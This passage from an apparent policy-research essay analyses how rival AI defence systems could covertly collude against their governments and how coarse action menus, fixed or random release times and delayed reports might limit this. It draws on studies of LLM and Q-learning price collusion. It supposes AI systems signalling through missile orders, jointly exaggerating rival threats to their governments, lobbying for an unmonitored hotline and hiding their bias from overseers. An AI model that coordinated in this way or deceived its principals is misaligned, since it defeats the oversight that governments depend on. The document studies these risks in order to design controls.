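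Language models are much faster because they don't have to learn from scratch. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in a similar market and told each to maximise its user's long-run profit. The agents saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and wrote notes to themselves between rounds. Their instructions did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a program. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

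In 42 runs of 300 rounds, the agents consistently charged more than the competitive price. In half the runs, the instructions pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, and the agents charged 1.69 on average. In the other half, the instructions only repeated the importance of profit, and prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly level. The researchers reran the second version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and found an average price of 1.79.

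To find out why, they rewound the original runs and replaced the agents' notes. A note about avoiding a price war raised the next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and a note about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. The agents also tended to follow each other's prices. In the higher-priced runs, if one agent's price was a dollar lower, the other's next price was about ten cents lower on average. This punishment is mild, so expecting a price war may have mattered more than actual retaliation.

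Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when the sellers differ. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model, and ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. The patient agents were told to use a discount factor of 0.95, while the impatient ones had a factor of 0.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
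| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |

The results for patience and visibility fit the theory of policing, since a deal is harder to sustain if one side ignores the future or cannot see a breach. But instructions do not always change patience easily. When Fish and colleagues told their agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, prices barely changed. The agents even wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction prompted them to reason about the future.

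A larger model paired with a smaller one took more than twice as long to converge as two identical models, but the pair reached almost the same price. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. A gap in ability between two states' systems is therefore not a reliable safeguard. The difficulty that five sellers had doesn't protect two states either, because their conflict has only two sides.

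The most recent evidence also suggests that seeing a rival's prices helps agents keep their own prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that hiding the rival's prices from each agent roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, whereas limiting the agents to 21 prices left prices at the monopoly level. Replacing the detailed history with a summary had about the same effect as hiding the prices. They ran each version only five times and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

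Hiding prices worked less well when the two agents had different designs. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's price noticed that it could still sell at high prices and gradually raised its own. The average price was 0.26. When both agents could see each other's prices, it was almost 0.36, the highest price allowed. Both averages were well above the competitive range. A defence system that could not see its enemy's moves directly might likewise infer from its own successes and losses that the enemy was holding back.

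Two programs can coordinate even if they share no training. Bichler and colleagues had a language model compete against a simple rule that raised its price one step after a round with a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From round 3, the model charged the same price as the rule. They split the customers, which the rule counted as a sale, so the price rose every round. Both reached the highest price allowed in round 21 and stayed there. This was a single run. At one move a day, reaching the highest price would have taken three weeks.

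Other experiments test decisions other than pricing. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by GPT-4 decided how much to produce, and prices averaged 12% to 32% above the Nash level. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms that could produce several goods divided the market between them without communicating directly, which is closer to a division of territory.

### Why such collusion may be fragile or accidental

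Sellers can end up charging high prices without having a deal. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied programs that play a prisoner's dilemma without knowing that another player exists. Each program tracks only the payoffs from its own two actions. If both use the same rule, with no randomness, they always make the same move. Each sees the payoff when both charge a high price and when both charge a low one, but never what it would earn by undercutting the other. The high price looks better, so both keep choosing it.

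Douglas and colleagues found that two programs of this deterministic kind always end up at the high price. Programs that keep making some random choices never stay there in the long run, but programs whose randomness fades away sometimes do. Adding a little randomness to a deterministic program may not prevent the high price.

Customers pay more in this case even though the programs have no plan and do not police each other, so calling them a cartel would be misleading. Two defence systems could fall into the same pattern, and restricting their communication would not prevent it.

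Collusion that programs learn together can also depend on a particular partner. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) trained Q-learning programs in pairs and then matched them with rivals from other pairs. The high prices consistently fell to roughly the competitive level, because each program had adapted too closely to its original partner. This is encouraging for states that train their systems separately and in secret.

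However, Eschenbaum and colleagues also found a restriction that made collusion more robust. When each program could react only to its own last price, not its rival's, the programs learned simpler strategies, which in some markets still produced collusion with a new partner. Restricting a system can therefore make it easier for unfamiliar systems to cooperate with it.

Critics also question how much these experiments reveal about real markets. According to the 2025 review by Bichler and colleagues, there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and other researchers have found that it does not lead to collusion if the programs explore enough. Dorner argued in 2021 that in complex markets, programs would struggle to understand each other, find a common basis for communication and commit to a deal. Language models have weakened this argument because they can recognise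 a price war from general knowledge, but they still have no obvious way to make a binding commitment.

### Bargains that need more bits

A price cartel is unusually easy to form. Sellers have to agree on only one number for each product, and they all know that higher prices would benefit the whole group. They also see the result of each move quickly and can try again if it fails.

A settlement over territory and weapons would need to cover much more. Suppose two systems have to decide who gets each of the 30 regions and choose one of eight limits on each side's forces there. That takes 7 bits per region, or 210 bits in total. On the 8-package menu, a single proposal would take 70 days, or 280 if the system had to keep using routine patrols as often as in the earlier example. A counter-offer could take just as long. By then the front line might have moved and made the proposal useless.

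The systems may also need to learn what the other side wants before making a sensible offer. Sending a complete ranking of the 30 regions by value takes another 108 bits. Slowing communication may therefore block an elaborate bargain even though it would not stop a price cartel.

Military deals are also harder to enforce. In a market, a seller that undercuts its rival earns more for a round or two, and the rival is still there to retaliate. If breaking the deal earned 100 points instead of 5 in the earlier example, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.98 for the deal to hold. If a surprise attack could destroy the other side's ability to respond, the threat of retaliation would not deter it.

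But rival systems may not need to agree on everything at once. One could withdraw from a single region and wait to see whether the other does the same. Each step requires only a bit or two of information and limits how much either side can gain by cheating. Some harmful deals also have almost no terms to settle. In *AI 2027*, each system exaggerates the other country's weapons to its own government, and two systems that both thought of this could do it without negotiating how to divide anything.

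The rival AIs could also use their few bits to get a better channel. Each could advise its government to set up a crisis hotline and let the AI draft the messages, which would sound like a reasonable way to prevent an accidental war. One unmonitored message of 137 characters on that line could carry as much information as a year of choices from the 8-package menu.

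## Can coarse options and fixed timing make coordination easier?

A coarse menu limits how much a move can convey, but it also leaves rival systems fewer options to agree on. Suppose two systems want to agree on a ceiling for each side's monthly missile orders. Naming a ceiling takes about 10 bits if they can order any number from 0 to 999, but about 1.6 bits if the menu offers only 0, 50 or 100. In both cases, a system can propose a ceiling in one move by ordering that many missiles. If neither system signals and each picks a ceiling at random, they match one time in 1,000 without the menu and one time in three with it.

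This saving applies only to deals about the moves on the menu, but any other proposal takes longer to send. A menu may therefore make a detailed secret bargain harder to reach while still helping two systems that only want to hold back together, which they can do through tacit collusion.

A short list also makes focal points clearer. On a free scale, 40, 60, 75 and 100 missiles might all seem natural ceilings, whereas a menu of 0, 50 and 100 has only one option between nothing and the maximum. Even a rule meant to restrain sellers can give them a focal point. Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2026), in *Ölpreisschock und Kraftstoffpreise*, cite evidence that fuel sellers use legal price ceilings as a reference point, which brings their prices closer together and makes implicit collusion easier. Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango's *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (2003) similarly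 found that many American credit card issuers in the early 1980s charged the highest interest rate their state allowed, even where competition should have led to a lower one.

A coarse menu also makes breaches easier to spot. Under a deal to order 50 missiles a month, a system with a free choice could order 60, and the rival's satellites might miss the difference. With the menu, it would have to order 100 to break the deal. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the systems then need less patience to keep the deal, unless the larger breach also brings a much larger gain.

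### When the steps are too large to undercut

Sellers often compete through small price cuts, which a coarse list of prices rules out. Suppose two shops sell the same product. Customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Both shops charge m cents above cost, and they can change their prices only in steps of t cents. Sharing the customers earns each shop m/2 per customer in the market, while undercutting by one step earns m − t. Undercutting therefore pays only if

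m − t > m/2, which means m > 2t.

The shops stop competing once their margin falls to two steps, which is 2 cents if the step is 1 cent and 50 cents if the step is 25 cents. Neither shop has to threaten the other to keep this margin.

Larger steps also make it easier to sustain higher margins through threats. If each shop responds to undercutting by selling at cost forever, they can keep a margin of m when the discount factor is at least

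δ = 1 − m / (2(m − t)).

For a margin of 10 cents, the threshold is 0.50 with tiny price steps, 0.44 with 1-cent steps and 0.38 with 2-cent steps. With 5-cent steps it is zero, because even a shop that ignores the future gains nothing by undercutting.

Some research on pricing algorithms suggests that coarse options can make coordination easier, but the evidence is mixed. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* (2022), Álvaro Cartea, Patrick Chang and José Penalva studied algorithms that quote prices for buying and selling securities. They concluded that a large tick size, the smallest permitted difference between prices, obstructs competition, while a small one lowers costs for traders but slows the algorithms' learning. Yet Hammond and colleagues cite Cartea and co-authors for a finding that a coarser price grid can hinder collusion. Both effects are possible because a coarse grid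 blocks undercutting but may also exclude the price a cartel would have chosen.

Timo Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) tested Q-learning sellers that took turns setting prices. With few permitted prices, they could learn to keep charging the same high price. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price. Prices in these cycles were still above the competitive level, so allowing more prices disrupted the collusion but did not eliminate it.

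### Stock dealers who skipped half the prices

In the early 1990s, Nasdaq stock dealers used a coarser price grid than their market's rules required. They quoted most shares in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded stocks in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) and found that dealers hardly ever used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of them, including Apple. This kept the gap between the best buying and selling prices, from which dealers made their money, at 25 cents or more.

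Christie and Schultz suggested that the dealers might be implicitly colluding, and national newspapers reported this on May 26 and 27, 1994. In a follow-up paper with Jeffrey Harris, they found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using many more odd eighths on May 27, and the average gap on those stocks fell by nearly half. Almost every dealer in Microsoft made this change at the same time.

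A convention of quoting only in quarters is easy to learn, and everyone can see when a dealer breaks it. But some economists disputed that the dealers were colluding. Paul Godek argued that brokers often sent their orders to a favoured dealer who promised to match the best price, so other dealers had little to gain by offering a better price. Others pointed out that people round prices in many markets where nobody suspects collusion.

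The US Justice Department sided with the dealers' critics, alleging that dealers had enforced the convention partly through phone calls to those who broke it. 24 firms settled the case in 1996. If the allegation was right, coarse prices helped the dealers coordinate but were not enough without private communication, which rival AI systems might not have.

### Germany's noon rule

A fixed schedule may help rivals coordinate even if they can still choose any price. Germany imposed one for price increases at all its petrol stations after oil prices rose sharply following the start of the Iran war on February 28, 2026. From April 1, stations could raise prices only once a day, at noon, but could still cut them at any time. They had been changing prices more than 20 times a day, with seven or eight peaks, and the government wanted to make prices more transparent and reduce short spikes.

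*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) compares prices at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the rule took effect. It calculates each station's margin by subtracting taxes and the wholesale price of fuel from the pump price. It then uses an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before the rule forward and measures how far margins depart from it afterward.

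Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre. The effect peaked at roughly 8 cents in the first week, which included part of the Easter holiday, and then settled at slightly under 6. The effect on diesel margins was not statistically significant. The estimate with the most controls was a rise of 2.3 cents with a standard error of 2.5, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 cents to a rise of about 7.

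The study had no control group, because the rule applied to every station in Germany on the same day. Anything else that raised petrol margins at the start of April would look like an effect of the rule, and the war was still disturbing fuel markets. The result is more credible because petrol margins had been fairly steady in the two weeks before, but two weeks is a short time to judge a trend. The data also end on April 15, so they cannot show whether the increase lasted.

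A later analysis, *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, reached a similar result with a different statistical model. It estimated that the rule raised petrol prices by nearly 5 cents and had no discernible effect on diesel prices. However, it also found that stations passed on to customers most of a temporary 16.7-cent fuel tax cut that began four weeks after the rule. This is what one would expect in a competitive market, since a strong cartel could have kept more of the cut.

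The rule made fuel prices easier to predict. The government's first review found that they had become steadier over the day but probably not lower, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. Newswav's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* reports that the ADAC motoring association found a record gap of 14.6 cents between the day's highest and lowest prices for E10 petrol. In September the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, considered the rule's future, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).

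### Higher prices without coordination

Prices could have risen even if the stations were not coordinating. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) models a single station with no rivals. If the station cuts its price while demand is low, it cannot raise the price again when demand picks up, so it has a reason to start the day with a high price.

Suppose the most profitable markup is 10 cents when demand is low and 40 cents when it is high, and that high and low demand are equally likely in each half of the day. A station that can change its price freely charges an average markup of 25 cents. Under the rule, it might charge 40 cents in the first half and lower its price only in the second, which raises the average to 32.5 cents. But in Denter's model, the average rises only when the station would rather sell nothing during a first half with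 low demand than lose the chance to charge more later. Real stations keep selling all day, so this effect probably explains only part of the German increase.

Margins rose about 0.8 cents less at large chains than at small and independent stations, which also fits poorly with a cartel run by the big chains. Jung and colleagues suggest that the large companies held back because they worried about their reputations and about regulators.

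The effect may also depend on which hour the rule picks. Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, used prices from before the war to model two competing stations. In February, petrol was most expensive at 7 a.m., when commuters had little choice, and cheapest at 7 p.m. The model gave the lowest average price when stations could raise prices only at 11 a.m. A station that cut its price in the evening could not raise it again before the next morning's rush, so it would charge the same price all day. Siemroth took no position on whether Germany should have such a rule.

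### Longer experience in Perth and Austria

Western Australia has had a stricter rule, FuelWatch, since 2001. Stations must submit the next day's prices each afternoon. The prices take effect at 6 a.m. and stay fixed for 24 hours, so a station that sees a rival undercutting it cannot respond until the following day.

This seems to have disrupted coordination at first. Breiderhoff and Dewenter cite a 2009 study by Zhongmin Wang in which prices initially fell, but companies then adapted and coordinated again. The Australian competition regulator credited the scheme with slightly lower prices, while academic critics argued that it helped sellers collude.

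In *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos followed every petrol station in Perth for 15 years. Starting around 2009, BP used its own prices to teach the other companies a pattern in which prices jumped every Thursday and then fell by 2 cents a day. The transition took about three years, and margins rose. The companies had settled on a shared day for price rises and a standard size for price cuts, both coarser than the rules required.

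FuelWatch cannot be the whole cause, because this pattern emerged about eight years after the scheme began. The scheme also publishes every station's prices, and the effects of publication are hard to separate from those of the fixed schedule. The case still shows that companies can learn to coordinate with one move a day, in years rather than the centuries the Q-learning programs would have needed at that pace.

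Austria's experience was more favourable. In 2009 it limited fuel stations to one price increase a day, at midnight, and in 2011 it moved the time to noon. Some studies found that the first rule lowered prices, especially for petrol, but that the effect faded. Others found no significant effect until the 2011 change. Austria introduced several measures within months of each other, so their separate effects are difficult to tell apart.

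One of those measures may explain why Austria did better than Germany. Austria's official price website listed the ten nearest stations but showed prices only for the five cheapest. Stations had to charge less than their rivals to have their prices shown, and they had less information about rivals that charged more. In Germany, all stations' prices are public in near real time.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of overlapping policies. Denter cites one by Justus Haucap and Hans Christian Müller, in which the Austrian rule tended to raise prices and profits compared with an unregulated market. Denter also cites Andreoli-Versbach and Franck, who studied the Italian petrol market and found that infrequent, large price changes could help companies coordinate. As in Perth and on Nasdaq, the sellers chose the coarse moves themselves.

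### Programs that update together

Simulations can vary timing while keeping everything else the same. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, did this with pairs of Q-learning sellers. Each seller updated its price at random times. Whenever one updated, the other updated at the same moment with probability q. At q = 0 they almost never moved together, and at q = 1 they always did. The researchers tested three kinds of seller:

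| What each seller could observe | Effect of moving at different times |
|---|---|
| Only its own profits | Collusion almost disappeared |
| The rival's average price since the seller's own last update | Collusion was weak unless the sellers usually moved together |
| The rival's current price | Collusion stayed strong even when they never moved together |

Sellers that see only their own profits, like the programs Douglas and colleagues studied, can end up charging high prices by accident. Suppose there are only two prices, high and low. When both sellers charge the low price, both earn less than expected. If they update together, they tend to return to the high price at the same time. If they update separately, the first seller to try the high price loses customers to the one still charging the low price, so it goes back to the low price.

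Making the sellers update at separate times can also end a pattern that has already formed. In one experiment, researchers let a pair of these sellers update together 100,000 times, then switched them to separate times. The sellers stopped returning to high prices and charged the low price most of the time.

Sellers that could see the rival's current price behaved differently because they could respond to it whenever they next moved. To check for punishment, Conjeaud and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price and recorded what both did next. These sellers still punished price cuts even when their updates never coincided. The researchers therefore suggest adding random noise to update times and recommend that platforms publish averages of past prices instead of current ones.

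These sellers were simple programs that each updated a million times, and the researchers did only ten runs per setting of the versions that observed a rival. Language models don't have to learn from scratch, so they may depend less on moving at the same moment. But those that Bichler and colleagues tested also charged less when they saw only a summary of past prices.

### From petrol stations to defence systems

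Two defence systems can be in a similar position to petrol sellers if both want their governments to order fewer missiles, send fewer patrols or delay an attack. A menu with an obvious "hold back" option and a fixed daily release could help them coordinate in the same way. It would help them much less with a secret treaty to divide territory, because no option on the menu specifies who gets which region.

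Clear limits and a predictable schedule also help governments that want to avoid an arms race. An outside observer can't tell whether a system is showing restraint because its government wants it to, or holding back when its government would want it to press an advantage.

The market evidence also comes from rules that applied to every seller, whereas a government might coarsen only its own system's options. If its system can order only 0, 50 or 100 missiles, the rival can easily check what that system is doing but can still cheat by small amounts. This makes it harder to threaten proportionate retaliation, because the restricted system must either ignore a small breach or respond with a full step of 50 missiles.

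A government could make conventions harder to form by periodically changing the quantities on its menu. If the options were 0, 50 and 100 one month and 0, 35 and 90 the next, the systems could not keep an agreement to order 50. They could still agree to order nothing or to choose the smallest option, so changing the menu disrupts only agreements that depend on the amounts that change.

### Fixed or random release times

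Fixed release times and times that officials draw by lot both stop an AI system from signalling through its timing, but fixed times make it easier for two systems to act together. If both states release their moves at noon, each system can hold back at noon and see at once whether the other did the same. If each state instead draws a random time in the 24-hour day, the two moves are eight hours apart on average, and the side that holds back first is exposed until the other moves.

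| Release times | What the systems can do | What is harder for them |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides at the same fixed time | Hold back together and compare moves immediately | Responding to a breach before the next round |
| Each side at a different fixed time | Take turns, with each responding to the other's latest move | Moving together |
| Each side at times its officials draw by lot | Respond to moves they have already seen | Moving together or predicting the next reply |

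Having rival systems act at separate fixed times does not reliably prevent coordination, because Klein's sellers took turns and still learned to charge high prices. Random times help most when a system has little information about its rival's latest move. Satellites and radar usually provide that information quickly, so defence systems are more like the sellers in the last row of the earlier table, whose collusion survived. Random timing would help a government more if it also gave its system delayed or averaged reports of the rival's moves, though this would make the system's advice somewhat worse.

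Long gaps between moves, whether fixed or random, can make a deal harder to enforce because a system that breaks it keeps its advantage until the other side can respond. Suppose each system values a payoff tomorrow at 99% of the same payoff today, and the deal holds only if the discount factor between rounds is at least 0.5. If both sides move every n days, that factor is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 0.5 once the rounds are 69 days apart. Few governments could let a defence system act only five times a year. If the systems valued tomorrow's payoff at 99.9% of today's, the gap would have to be nearly two years to prevent the deal.

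A government can randomise its own schedule without the rival's consent, and two independent schedules will rarely coincide. But the rival can undo this if its system can act at any time. Conjeaud and colleagues point out that q can also represent how efficiently one seller detects the other's price change and updates in response. A system that responds to every move within minutes would synchronise the two sides again, even if the first one moved at random times.

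## How much competence does a coarse menu cost?

When the best action is not on the menu, an AI system has to take the nearest one available. In some tasks the difference hardly matters, but in others it grows until the system loses control, or an opponent learns to exploit it.

### When the nearest option is almost as good

Suppose the best action is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the loss is the square of the distance between that number and the action the system takes. A menu of k evenly spaced options splits the range into k intervals of width 1/k, with one option in the middle of each. The system then misses by at most 1/(2k), and its average loss is

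1/(12k²).

| Options | Bits a move can carry | Average loss | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0208 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0052 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.0013 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

Each extra bit doubles the number of options and cuts the loss by a factor of four. With a single fixed option, the average loss would be 0.0833, so two options remove three-quarters of that loss and eight remove 98%.

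If a country might need anywhere from 0 to 800 interceptor missiles, the closest option on a menu of 50, 150 and so on up to 750 will be off by 25 on average. A government that cannot tolerate a shortfall could instead list 100, 200 and so on up to 800 and always round up. On average, it would then buy 50 more missiles than it needs.

Squared error gives little weight to small errors, which makes a coarse menu look better than it should. If every missing missile does the same amount of harm, the loss is proportional to the size of the error, and an extra bit only halves it.

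The loss also falls more slowly as the menu grows when one menu covers several quantities. A menu of eight national postures can give three independent quantities only two levels each. The loss on each quantity is then 0.0208, 16 times the loss with eight levels. Giving each quantity eight levels would take 512 postures, or 9 bits.

Blumrosen, Nisan and Segal (2007), in *Auctions with Severely Bounded Communication*, found a similar pattern in single-item auctions where each bidder has only k possible bids. They measured efficiency by the winner's value for the item. If two bidders' values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the higher value averages 0.667, while the winner of a lottery values the item at 0.5 on average. The best auction with only two possible bids achieves 0.648, which is eight-ninths of the possible improvement over a lottery.

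In that auction, Alice bids high if her value is above 1/3, Bob bids high if his is above 2/3, and Bob wins ties. The item can go to the wrong person only if both values fall in the same third of the range, when the two values are close anyway. With k bids, the chance that both values fall in the same interval is roughly 1/k, and a mistake then loses at most about 1/k in value, so the expected loss is of order 1/k². For two bidders with uniform values, the smallest possible expected loss is 1/(6(2k − 1)²), so the bound is tight.

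The result assumes a fixed number of bidders, independent values, and a designer who knows how likely each value is. If the values are correlated or the designer does not know their distributions, the loss can be of order 1/k, so short menus do much worse. Officials who write a menu for a war that hasn't happened are probably in that position. Blumrosen and colleagues also note that in auctions of many different items, the communication required can grow exponentially with the number of items.

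The menu reduces competence only slightly in these examples because the system errs mainly when two options are almost equally good. In those same cases, however, it can signal through its choice with almost no loss in performance. For example, when the ideal order is 101 missiles, it can signal by choosing 50 or 150.

### When errors grow between moves

Some tasks have a minimum number of bits below which no controller can succeed. If someone balancing a pole does nothing about a small tilt, it soon becomes a large one. The data-rate theorem says that if an error multiplies by a factor of a between moves, a controller can keep it within bounds only if it gets at least

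log₂ a

bits of information per move. For an error that triples, the minimum is about 1.58 bits, however clever the controller is. The theorem concerns information that reaches the controller, but it also limits menus, because a choice among k actions can reflect at most log₂ k bits about the error.

Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example where two actions are enough to keep an error bounded. The error grows by half at each step, and an outside shock then moves it by up to 0.5 in either direction. The controller can only push by 1.5 left or right. If it always pushes against the error, the error stays within 2 of zero.

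Controlling an error that triples takes four actions, such as pushes of 1.5 and 4.5 in each direction. If the error is between 1 and 2, tripling and a shock take it to between 2.5 and 6.5, and a push of 4.5 brings it back within 2. With only three actions, the controller would have no room for any shock. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that in general the number of options has to exceed the growth factor, and that the next whole number above it is enough.

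Unlike a fixed menu, their controller can make larger corrections after an unusually large shock. Suppose a shock pushes the tripling error to 2.5, just outside the range that the four fixed actions can handle. Even if the system always uses the strongest of the four and no more shocks occur, the error goes to 3, then 4.5, then 9, and keeps growing. A government could keep a second menu of larger actions for emergencies. If officials decide when to use it, the system cannot send a message by switching menus.

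Acting less often makes the problem worse. An error that triples every day grows 2,187-fold in a week, so a system that acts once a week would need at least 2,188 options. An 8-item menu used once a week can control only errors that grow by less than 35% a day. Fewer moves and fewer options both reduce covert communication, but a task like this limits how far a government can cut both at once.

The same limit applies to what the system can see. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* that a system's observations must supply at least as many bits as the theorem requires, summed over all the growing errors. If one error doubles at each step and another triples, the minimum is 2.58 bits. Delaying or averaging a defence system's reports of a rival's moves to disrupt coordination could therefore leave the system unable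 to respond to a fast-moving threat.

A task that is hard to control also leaves less room for collusion. A menu of four options carries 2 bits per step. If the system needs 1.58 of those bits to control the tripling error, it has at most 0.42 left for covert messages. It can free up more only by letting the error grow, which its principal would eventually notice.

The theorem has exceptions when the shocks follow a very simple pattern. Sahai and Mitter mention a case where the error quadruples at each step but the shocks are always exactly +1 or −1, so one bit per step is enough instead of two. More importantly, the theorem assumes a constant growth rate, and no such equation describes a political crisis. The theorem fits an air-defence battle better, where a small error in tracking a missile can quickly become too large to correct.

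### Robots that use only full power

Experiments with simulated robots suggest that two options per motor can be enough for some difficult tasks. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, trained programs to control simulated bodies, including a walking humanoid, a running cheetah and a dog. They compared the usual setup, in which each motor can apply any force within a range, with "bang-bang" control, in which each motor can only push at full strength in one direction or the other.

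The restricted programs did about as well as the unrestricted ones on most tasks, with four learning methods. They also coped about equally well with noisy or delayed sensors and with changes to the robot's weight or friction. Many of the unrestricted programs had learned to use mostly extreme forces anyway.

The restriction hurt performance when the task penalized effort. In one task, a cart has to swing a pole upright and keep it there with as little effort as possible. Bang-bang control did both, but it wasted effort while balancing because it could not make small corrections. Seyde and colleagues warn that constant switching between extremes could also wear out a real robot.

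Two features of these tasks make the result hard to apply to rival AI systems. First, the robots act many times a second and their bodies smooth out the jerks, so a program can approximate half power by alternating between the extremes. A navy that acts once a day cannot get the effect of sending half its fleet by sending the whole fleet every other day. Second, each motor has its own two options. The simulated humanoid has 21 motors, so it still has about two million combinations to choose from at every step, and each choice can carry up to 21 bits.

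### Opponents who know the menu

An opponent, unlike nature, can deliberately exploit the gaps in a fixed menu. If a country can deploy only 0, 50 or 100 interceptors, and needs one for each incoming missile, a rival can fire 51 missiles and force it to either let one through or deploy 100 interceptors.

Poker provides the best evidence of how much competence an AI loses with a coarse menu. In no-limit Texas hold'em, a player can bet any number of their chips, so they can have about 20,000 possible actions. Programs usually reduce these to a short list, such as fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (2013) points out that a program with $20,000 in chips probably gains little from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet.

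A much shorter list can lead to heavy losses. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested a program that used only the four options above. They measured losses per hand in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two compulsory bets. Against an opponent limited to the same four options, the program could lose at most 90. Against one that could also use other bet sizes, it lost 2,403, more than three times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand.

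The main cause was that the program treated each of its opponent's bets as the nearest size on its own list, because its strategy covered only those sizes. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives the example of a bet of 12,000 chips that a program has to treat as either 10,000 or 15,000, so it cannot properly work out whether calling is worthwhile. Choosing between the two nearest sizes at random helped only a little.

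Programs can avoid this mistake by computing a new response to the actual bet. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) tested this with bets of three-quarters of the pot, which older programs treated as either half the pot or the whole pot. The program became harder to exploit as it considered more ways the opponent might play the rest of the hand.

This suggests that a government should restrict what its system can do but not how precisely it sees the rival's moves. Newer poker programs already work this way. DeepStack and Libratus beat professional players in late 2016 and early 2017. Both considered only a limited list of bets when they searched for a response, according to *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020). *Student of Games* (2021) describes a program that can only fold, call, or bet an amount between half the pot and the whole pot, drawn at random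 for each hand. It reports that programs with short lists of actions can still play strongly in the full game.

A government could also benefit if officials drew the size of each missile order at random from a suitable range. Its rival could not plan around a known number, and the AI system could not use the amount to send a message, though the system would still choose whether to order.

AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program for the war game StarCraft II, played well even with a limit on how often it could act. Critics of an early version complained that it won partly through bursts of superhuman speed. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes a later version that was limited to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds and still ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

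That limit still left a very large channel for covert communication. AlphaStar chose each action from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities, so each action could carry up to 86 bits, which allowed up to about 380 bits per second. The result shows that a system can give up speed it does not need and remain very strong, but it is little evidence of how well AlphaStar would play with only eight options.

### Limiting an adviser with its own preferences

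In describing these losses, we have assumed that the system wants what its principal wants. If it doesn't, restricting its choices can improve the results even without collusion. In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), the economist Bengt Holmström modeled a principal who depends on a better-informed but biased agent. The principal cannot use payments to correct the bias, but can decide in advance which actions the agent may choose from.

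Suppose the best action is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but the system always prefers an action 0.1 higher, perhaps because it wants its government to buy more weapons. The government's average loss under different rules is:

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Free choice | 0.0100 |
| Free choice up to 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| Eight evenly spaced options | 0.0101 |
| One fixed action of 0.5 | 0.0833 |

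The best rule lets the system choose any action up to 0.9. In general, if the bias is b, the cap should be 1 − b. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the government does best to choose a fixed action and ignore the system.

In *Optimal Delegation* (2008), Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek extended this analysis and found that the best rule is a continuous range when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Under delegation theory, the best rule for a slightly biased system is therefore a ceiling, and only the danger of communication can justify a coarse menu. But the eight options in the table lose only about 1% more than free choice, so a government that fears collusion would give up very little by using them.

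Gaps between options are more useful when a system reacts too weakly. Suppose the best action is still between 0 and 1, but the system prefers to move only a fifth of the way from 0.5 towards it. If the best action is 1, for example, the system prefers 0.6. If it can choose freely, its government loses 0.053 on average. With only two options, 0.25 and 0.75, the system picks the better one every time, and the average loss falls to 0.021. Eight evenly spaced options would not help, because the system would always choose one of the middle two, and the average loss would be 0.056.

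A system that goes easy on a rival might respond to every threat, but never strongly enough. A menu without moderate options would force it to respond properly or visibly fail to respond. But the same menu would be dangerous in a crisis where a moderate response was right. To design the menu, the government would also have to know which way its system is biased, and a colluding system could hide its bias until the menu was in place.

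### Restricting what one AI can tell another

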